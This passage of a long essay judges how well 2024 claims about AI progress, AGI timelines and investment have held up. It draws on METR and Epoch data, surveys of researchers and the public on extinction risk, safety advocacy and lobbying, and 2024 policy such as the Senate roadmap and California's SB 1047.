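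Most of the step from GPT-4 to o1 in the table falls in the easy stretch, so METR's chart probably overstates the improvement made by o1, the first reasoning model. The later steps were harder, but they got less attention from people who had already decided whether AI was overhyped.

The tasks also leave out a lot of what makes work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes through METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task automatically, nobody has to coordinate with others, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. A graduate in her first job spends much of the day coordinating with people and doing work that a computer can't score and where mistakes matter.

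METR is also part of the community whose beliefs it is helping to test. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that METR shares a Berkeley coworking space with AI safety groups and gets free computing credits from AI companies. But METR publishes its data and its doubts, which is how its critics found so much to criticize.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a separate measure that combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar pattern. The best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of 16 points in the first 21 months and 25 in the next 21. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the acceleration on this index to April 2024, the same year that people began to talk about a plateau.

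### AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI depends on AI research, so the most important new evidence is a report METR published on 5 November 2026, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

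METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Aschenbrenner expected this use of AI in research to turn AGI into superintelligence, but in 2024 he had no trend line for it.

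The report surprised some of the people most worried about AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the pace of progress several months ahead of "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario that many readers had thought wildly aggressive. He noted that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

There are good reasons not to treat the matter as settled. Anthropic blacked out most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, saying it could help competitors. People at Anthropic who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet measured progress had only doubled. The gap probably arose partly because much of the extra output went to waste while researchers waited for experiments to run, and partly because people are bad at estimating their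 own productivity. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration.

Naam's main argument rests on figures published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff actually give it. He estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's number to allow for vague requests and broken tools. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

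Some of that gap comes from how METR measures time. Its benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of three or four. If the real-world horizon doubled every four months, it would take about 20 months, until after the end of 2027, to reach the current benchmark estimates. Naam thinks the real-world horizon is growing more slowly.

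METR's researchers have also started testing models on messier work, and published their results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their gains on tasks that a computer can check continued on an exponential path.

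An earlier METR experiment found a similar pattern when it compared costs. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that a human contributor spends about $2,500 of effort on each 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to find improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that AI was cheaper than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The two best models found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. All six models dated from mid-2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has since trained stronger ones.

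Choosing what to try next is a large part of a researcher's job, and so far it's the part where the evidence that AI can do the work is weakest. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore unproven, but it is much harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. Giving AGI by 2027 a chance of about one in ten, as Saunders did for catastrophically dangerous AI, still looks sensible, while calling the idea science fiction does not.

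The people closest to these results also disagree on the date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", who now thinks the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". It also reports that most people who share his fears still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

### The money and the government

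In the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4's cluster drew about 10 megawatts. He expected the largest clusters to draw about 100 megawatts in 2024, 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch AI put the largest working AI data centre in September 2026, Elon Musk's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A data centre's capacity isn't the same as the size of one training run, and in mid-2025 the biggest runs were well behind his forecast. But his forecast of a hundredfold increase in power was very good, since it came within a few per cent.

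Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to grow more slowly than the largest clusters, from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Some of that is for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so AI investment may not have exceeded his estimate, but it is unlikely to have fallen far short. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* argues that SpaceX could have 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027, a year before Aschenbrenner expected a cluster that size.

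Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast has held up a little less well. He noted that OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, supposed that a big technology company might be earning $10 billion a year from AI by early 2025, and extended the doubling to reach $100 billion by mid-2026. He called this a very naive extrapolation. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Both figures are unaudited, and annualised revenue is usually one strong month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Aschenbrenner's list of likely candidates included Google, Microsoft and Meta, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

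His political forecasts look much weaker. He expected the government to have "some form" of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the companies no longer running the race themselves. In December 2026 the companies still run it. Mother Jones describes a patchwork of state laws, White House agreements and arguments in Congress, under which outside evaluators such as METR get into a laboratory only if the company lets them.

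Dubach counts eight of Aschenbrenner's technical and infrastructure forecasts as confirmed and eight others as falsified, including a voluntary merger of the laboratories, trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. "Falsified" seems premature for forecasts due in 2027 or 2028. *A Two-Year Scorecard*, a partly AI-written review from June 2026, is more cautious. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fall behind), two as open and two as too early to grade.

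His good forecasts extended a trend from 15 years of data on computing power. His bad ones relied on an analogy with the Manhattan Project, because he had no comparable data on how Congress acts when frightened.

### What the skeptics got right and wrong

The claim that AI had stopped making large gains was wrong by METR's measure, Epoch AI's index and the ARC puzzles. It was also the version of skepticism that most people heard. LeCun and the AAAI respondents had made a narrower claim, that scaling up existing language models would not produce human-level AI, and the disappointment of GPT-4.5 is some evidence for it. The largest improvements since have come from training models with reinforcement learning, having them reason at length and giving them tools.

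The AGI Friday writer couldn't say whether Aschenbrenner would be right if the jump he predicted arrives, but nearly all of it comes from "unhobbling" and very little from bigger base models. He would be right about the outcome, because unhobbling was always part of his forecast. But his 100,000-fold figure leaves it out, so the most quantitative part of his argument would account for less of the jump than he thought. Epoch AI's explanation is more favorable to him. It thinks GPT-4.5 disappointed because companies had moved their computing from pre-training to later stages of training, and it expected pre-training to return to its old trend.

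The skeptics' argument about money holds up better. In 2024, Cahn multiplied Nvidia's annual sales by four to estimate the revenue needed to justify them. Nvidia sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune. That is a rate of $356 billion a year, which by Cahn's method would require about $1.4 trillion in revenue. The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion. Even with generous allowances for all other companies, the gap is larger in dollars than the $500 billion Cahn worried about.

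The gap is shrinking in relative terms, though. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $3.4 billion when Cahn wrote his second essay and has since grown roughly 20-fold, while the chip sales in his calculation have a little more than doubled. Cahn's test was also always stricter on fast-growing companies, since they were buying chips for customers they didn't have yet. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of computing they use to sell access to their models, at a cost of around $12 billion. That estimate comes from the firm's own model of the business and assumes there will be enough customers.

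Skeptics also distrust the profits around the boom. DSHR's Blog (2026) relays a calculation that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating income in the first quarter of 2026, much of it paper gains on investments that are hard to sell. Those gains inflated the earnings of the S&P 500 by about 12%. If the investments are in AI companies, rising valuations for those companies make their backers look more profitable, which helps keep the valuations up. It is not yet clear whether this is a bubble.

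Covello set a rough deadline of the end of 2025 for important uses of AI to appear. Programming has become one, and investors have not lost interest. Outside programming, he could still find plenty of evidence for his view.

A New York Times article from early 2026, reprinted in Malaysia's The Star as *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, cites a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 80% of firms said AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment. Gallup found that 38% of employees at the end of 2025 thought their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as three months earlier. Altman himself said adoption felt "surprisingly slow" given what was possible.

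American firms are adopting AI, but not quickly. The share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. McKinsey found the same month that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%.

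Even in software, where AI is strongest, much of the gain never reaches customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that people did not download more software as a result. Writing code was evidently not the main thing holding these projects back, since somebody still has to decide what to build, check it, and persuade people to want it.

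A more intelligent model isn't always more useful. In December 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessors but had gone backwards on "many forms of usefulness". He was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

None of this counts against the insiders on the speed of research, because a laboratory can double its pace while other businesses carry on as before. But it does count against the people who expected businesses to notice straight away. Aschenbrenner was partly one of them. He thought companies could easily adopt drop-in remote workers because they could hire one like a person, without reorganizing. Nobody has yet built an AI worker reliable enough to test this properly.

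### Whether they had good reasons at the time

Suppose two people at a San Francisco party in 2024 both predicted that AI would be far better at programming within two years. One had looked at compute trends and at past failed predictions about how AI would do on exams, while the other was repeating a rumor from a friend. Both turned out to be right, but only the first had given others a reason to believe the prediction.

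By that standard, the insiders' belief in continued progress was well founded. The trend data was public, and people who predicted the trend would stop had repeatedly been wrong. Anyone could have checked this in June 2024, and a few outsiders did. The belief that progress would reach AGI by 2027 had much weaker support, because it depended on comparing models to schoolchildren and on an untested guess about what automated researchers could do. That argument would still be weak even if AGI did arrive in 2027.

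The skeptics should also be judged by the evidence they had at the time. Covello and Cahn had good reason to doubt that the spending would pay off when OpenAI was earning $3.4 billion a year, and that would be true even if revenue had since covered every cost. The people who said in November 2024 that progress had plateaued had accurate reports about pre-training, but they had also had two months to try o1, which was evidence against a plateau.

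The laboratories' private evidence is still the hardest to judge from outside. According to Zvi's account of the METR report, someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that progress has been steady, apart from one jump with Mythos. The case for a general acceleration depends on three models that finished training between July and October 2026 and are not available to the public. In December 2024, OpenAI staff likewise had access to o3 before the public did, and outsiders could check their claims when OpenAI released it four months later.

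## Whether urgency about AI risk was confined to a small elite

Surveys from the time don't support the idea that a small elite was alarmed about AI while the public was calm. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few hundred people understood what was coming suggests such a divide, but someone could be right in 2024 about how fast AI would improve and feel no urgency about its risks. Few people worked on those risks full time, however, and a handful of donors paid for much of their work.

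### Pew's two surveys

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares how the public and AI experts answered many of the same questions. The public's answers come from Pew's 12–18 August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults. The 1,013 experts, all in the United States, answered online between 14 August and 31 October.

No register of AI experts exists, so Pew Research Center compiled a list of authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences and emailed 7,933 people, according to its *Methodology* (2025). After few people replied to the first invitations, Pew waited for the autumn term to begin, rewrote the email and offered a $25 gift card. About 13% eventually answered. Pew could not weight the answers because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts, so the results describe only the people who replied.

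| Percentage of each group | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| Feel more excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| Feel more concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| Think AI will benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Think AI will harm them personally | 15 | 43 |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 39 | 64 |
| Are highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
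| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56 | about 60 |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |

If "elite" means people with professional knowledge of AI, the public was more worried than the elite. The experts were about three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, and the public was more than three times as likely as the experts to feel mainly concerned. About 38% of each group were neither mainly excited nor mainly concerned, and most of them presumably felt both equally.

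The gap nearly disappears in the last three rows, where experts distrusted the companies and regulators almost as much as the public did. Experts also expected AI to do more in some areas. For example, 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Much of the experts' optimism therefore came from how they felt about powerful AI, and some expected more from it than the public did.

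Pew found that 43% of the public expected AI to harm them personally, well above the 27% that YouGov found in March 2024. Pew worded its question differently and a third of its respondents were unsure, so both results could be accurate, but it now seems less certain that Americans felt personally safe from AI.

These results are weak evidence of how urgent the public considered AI risk, because Pew mainly asked about jobs, daily life, elections and medicine. Respondents who were more concerned than excited may have been thinking about their jobs, since 56% of the public was highly concerned about job losses. The public was more worried than the experts, but not necessarily about the same things as Leike.

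Pew's experts were also a broader group than laboratory staff. They were drawn from conferences that included NeurIPS and AAAI, where leading researchers publish, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York, a healthcare summit and a University of Missouri conference on government policy and law. Someone who uses language models to sort insurance paperwork could tell Pew that AI would be good for the country without having any view on superintelligence. Views also differed by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Pew got too few answers from people at non-profits, where many of those campaigning about extinction worked, to report them separately.

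### What AI researchers thought about extinction

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about catastrophe. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues released the results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in January 2024 and later published them in a journal. The team repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. This second survey is the best record of what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

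Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited to the later survey replied. The team analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
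| Even odds that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Chance of extinction or similar, median | – | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, mean | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The second and third rows describe nearly the same event, yet their dates are more than 50 years apart in every survey. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 and 2116, so alarmed and relaxed readers could both cite it. Kannegieter's figure for the automation of all labour, which he used against Aschenbrenner, seems to be the later one. The form of the question also affected the answers. Researchers who gave a probability for a fixed year put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who gave a year for a fixed probability put it 17 years away.

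The 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Aschenbrenner named the same year for AGI, which he defined less strictly. So awareness of the possibility was not confined to a few hundred people. But the forecast is an average, so the 10% could mean that every researcher saw a one-in-ten chance, or that one in ten was certain and the rest saw no chance.

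On the general risk question, the team asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median doubled between the two surveys, but this probably overstates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% if a few people change their minds. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

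Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered the January 2024 headlines, which all gave some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A common objection was that people already afraid of AI were the most likely to fill in the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answered that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate was also 5% among those who had given that subject little or no thought.

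That last point is a strong reply to the charge of bias, but if people who can't remember thinking about a subject give the same answer as everybody else, their 5% may mean no more than "I can't rule it out". Grace says the numbers are rough and that the survey's main use is to show that not all AI researchers are confident that things will be fine.

Selection can produce large differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put a slightly altered version of the question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

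The AI Impacts and Pew surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest. In 2023, 68% of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Many of the optimistic experts Pew surveyed might have given similar odds if Pew had asked.

The general question about extinction set no time frame, so a researcher could give a 10% chance without feeling any urgency. The closest measure of urgency is a question about which pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a *much* slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. So at most about a third of these researchers felt something like urgency about risk, and some of them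 may have wanted to slow down for other reasons. That is still a far larger minority than Aschenbrenner's few hundred people.

Researchers also ranked their worries much as the public did. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

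Both sides have overstated what experts agree on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race, claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its main evidence includes the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but 62% did not. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". He is right about the spread, but disagreement over whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 25% is hardly reassuring.

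### The people inside the laboratories

Grace's team thinks its later sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the sample was drawn from. Nobody seems to have polled laboratory staff properly in 2024. Toner gave the Senate her impression of when they expected AGI, which doesn't show how worried they were about it. Thirteen people from companies with thousands of employees signed the June letter, but the equity clauses at OpenAI make it hard to know how many others agreed.

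More people from AI companies have since estimated the risk of extinction. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates from around September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about half, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the three estimates would be meaningless because they cover different periods and conditions.

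Irving was one of 12 people in video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released in 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. The interviews show that people with serious jobs at the laboratories hold these views, but not how common the views are there.

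Some of this urgency is probably newer than 2024. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, "now" sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had already worried about AI for many years, so the change was in how soon he expected trouble.

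Researchers outside the laboratories may also have become more concerned about AI risk. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, in which almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced work. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. If this is the same poll, the figures are consistent, since the remainder would be those who wanted to stop. A sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten points even with random selection, so the comparison with 34% in 2024 is only suggestive.

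### Speeding up and slowing down

People around San Francisco who expected AGI disagreed bitterly about whether to build it quickly. The loudest advocates of speed in 2023 and 2024 were the effective accelerationists, or e/acc. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, promoted the movement anonymously online as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. He and his followers thought the universe naturally tended toward more intelligence and energy use, and that trying to slow this growth was futile and harmful.

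Andreessen gave the movement money and respectability. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he argued that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because it would delay cures, and he listed existential risk among the enemy's ideas. In June 2023 he had written that an AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He wanted to go faster partly because he did not believe AI would become the danger Leike feared. On whether AI would kill everyone, he was closer to many hype skeptics than to Verdon, some of whose followers were untroubled by the idea of machines taking humanity's place.

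The campaign to slow AI development drew on two Bay Area communities that overlapped heavily with the laboratories' staff. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many had settled on preventing human extinction. The rationalists, whose best-known writer on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been arguing about superintelligence in Berkeley long before ChatGPT. Some people from these circles joined AI companies to make them safer. Others, including some of their friends and former housemates, thought that joining helped cause the disaster.

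The heads of the AI companies took a third position, warning of the risk while continuing to build the technology. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has estimated a 10–25% chance of something going wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Their usual defence is that someone will build AGI regardless, so it had better be someone careful. That could be true of one company, but every company can make the same argument, so it gives no reason to trust any particular one.

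Aschenbrenner did not fit any of these groups. In the last chapter of "Situational Awareness" he criticised both the people calling for a pause and the accelerationists, whom he thought unserious about AGI, and argued for what he called "AGI realism". He wanted the United States to build superintelligence first, quickly and under government control. He feared catastrophe and wanted action now, so by the definition used here he was as urgent as any protester, but he wanted nearly the opposite action. People in San Francisco who worried about AGI therefore did not agree on what to do about it.

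### Fellows, lobbyists and protesters

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that the network would draw Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would bind companies now. They also pointed to the foundation's ties to AI laboratories, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

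Horizon and Open Philanthropy answered that the fellowship ran independently and did not speak for its funder. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that a donor was dictating policy, because a fellow in a senator's office takes orders from the senator. But a foundation can still shift a debate by deciding which subject gets a dozen extra experts, and very few other donors were paying for experts on AI at the time.

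That December, Politico found similar arrangements elsewhere. The think tank RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran another group of congressional AI fellows with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, so people who worried about extinction were not the only ones paying for advice to Congress.

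In February 2024 Politico reported that two non-profits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, had begun lobbying Congress directly about the risk of human extinction from AI, funded mostly by technology fortunes. Critics saw this as a distraction that would help the largest companies, which could most easily afford licences and tests. The two groups were a small part of the lobbying on AI. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as the year before.

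Street protests about AI risk were tiny. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, held demonstrations in 13 countries on 13 May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. *Time* reported about 20 people at the London protest. A protest outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco that February drew a few dozen.

The advocates did better in the polls. Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute in 2023 to show politicians that voters wanted AI under control. In its first poll, which YouGov carried out that July, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Polls commissioned to support a cause deserve some suspicion, because the sponsor chooses the questions and decides what to publicise. But YouGov had also found majority support for a pause when it asked its own questions that spring. *Multiple Polls Find Most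 Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

Colson was right that most people expressed concern about AI when asked, but hardly any of them ranked it high enough among their priorities to vote on it, write to Congress about it or protest outside an office in London.

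### Officials or the public

Advocates drew opposite lessons from this. Those who focused on persuading officials, including many in the think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded, thought that a few hundred people in Washington would make the decisions that mattered and would listen to discreet, well-informed experts. Many of them feared that a mass campaign would make AI a partisan issue, as climate change had become, and that half of Congress would then oppose anything the campaign supported. They also worried that slogans would leave out the uncertainty. An expert can say "perhaps 10%" in a private briefing and sound careful, but it is easy to laugh at a placard reading "we are all going to die" if nothing has happened a year later.

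Others thought this approach had already failed. Holly Elmore, who ran PauseAI's American branch, argued in 2023 that safety groups had neglected the public even though polls showed it was on their side. She thought outside pressure would also help the insiders, because a demand for a complete pause makes a request for safety tests look moderate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit co-founded by Yudkowsky, had spent two decades on the theory of safe AI. In January 2024 it announced that it no longer expected the research to succeed in time and would turn to policy and communication. That May it said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. No official could deliver that without a great deal of public support, so the institute had little choice but to address the public. *Wired* reported the same month that PauseAI's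 members were split over how disruptive their protests should be.

Part of the disagreement was about time. Building a movement usually takes years. Someone who shared Aschenbrenner's timeline might reasonably think there was no time for one, and that only a few briefings in the right offices could work before 2027. But officials who are hearing from 450 other organisations have little reason to do anything difficult unless voters care, and if voters don't, even good briefings would fail.

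The other part of the question was whether people who were concerned about AI would come to treat it as a priority. If they cared little because nothing had yet happened to them, a campaign in 2024 was mostly early, and its organisers would be well placed if something did happen. If they cared little because they did not believe in AGI, a campaign would first have to persuade them of something that seemed obvious in San Francisco, and a protest of twenty people was unlikely to do that. The 2024 polls fit either explanation.

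## What the divide meant for AI policy in 2024

Officials had to take positions on AI in 2024 even if they were undecided about AGI. The Senate published a plan, California's legislature passed a safety bill, and President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security. By the end of the year, people in the White House and on a congressional commission on China were treating very powerful AI as a real prospect, but no American government had adopted new binding safety rules for the largest models.

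### The Senate's roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, ran the Senate's main effort on AI policy with one other Democrat and two Republicans. In 2023 the four senators held three briefings for their colleagues and nine closed forums with more than 150 experts, where they heard the case for AGI and most of the cases against it. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang came to the first forum, as did the presidents of the largest union federation and the Writers Guild. A month later, Andreessen attended another forum with Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

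The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its 31-page report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024, the day after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. In the introduction, the senators list "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that brought them together. They discuss AGI much later, in the chapter on national security, which also covers using AI to manage space debris. They note that experts disagree about what AGI means and when anyone will achieve it, and they ask Senate committees to define it, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then devise a policy.

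The senators set out to record areas of consensus, and on AGI the 150 people involved could agree only that somebody should study it. They also agreed on funding. The roadmap's one large figure is at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, which the senators wanted "as soon as possible". They took the figure from a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which predates ChatGPT, so the request didn't depend on anyone's AGI timeline.

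On safety, the senators encouraged companies to test their models and withhold any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to work out when the government should require testing before release. These were sensible questions, but the senators set no deadline for answering them. The lawyers Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) observed in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the senators did not contemplate a comprehensive AI law like Europe's. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024), judged such a law unlikely in that Congress. It was right, and Congress had still not passed one in August 2025, when Werner updated *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

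### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the state senate, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It was the year's most serious attempt to turn urgent concern about AI risk into law.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have applied to very few companies. It defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it also covered companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, send it to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused or imminently threatened serious harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).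 Serious harm meant mass deaths, or at least $500 million in damage from something like a cyberattack on the power grid.

None of the duties in SB 1047 required anyone to believe in AGI. A legislator who thought AGI was nonsense could still worry about a chatbot that helped somebody make a pathogen. Opponents attacked the bill as though it depended on AGI. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, published by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, the group's Todd O'Boyle said the legislature was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Hype fatigue helped the industry's lobbyists here, even though some of the companies they defended were telling investors that AGI was close.

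The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that the rules were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Newsom in August that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Insiders lobbied on both sides, so the dispute was not simply San Francisco against everyone else. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, many of them contradicting their employers, signed a letter supporting the bill on 9 September, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

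Scientists were also divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai. Some opponents thought the danger was imaginary. Others, including people who publish models for anyone to download, feared that they could not guarantee what strangers might later do with their work, an objection that would hold even if the danger were real.

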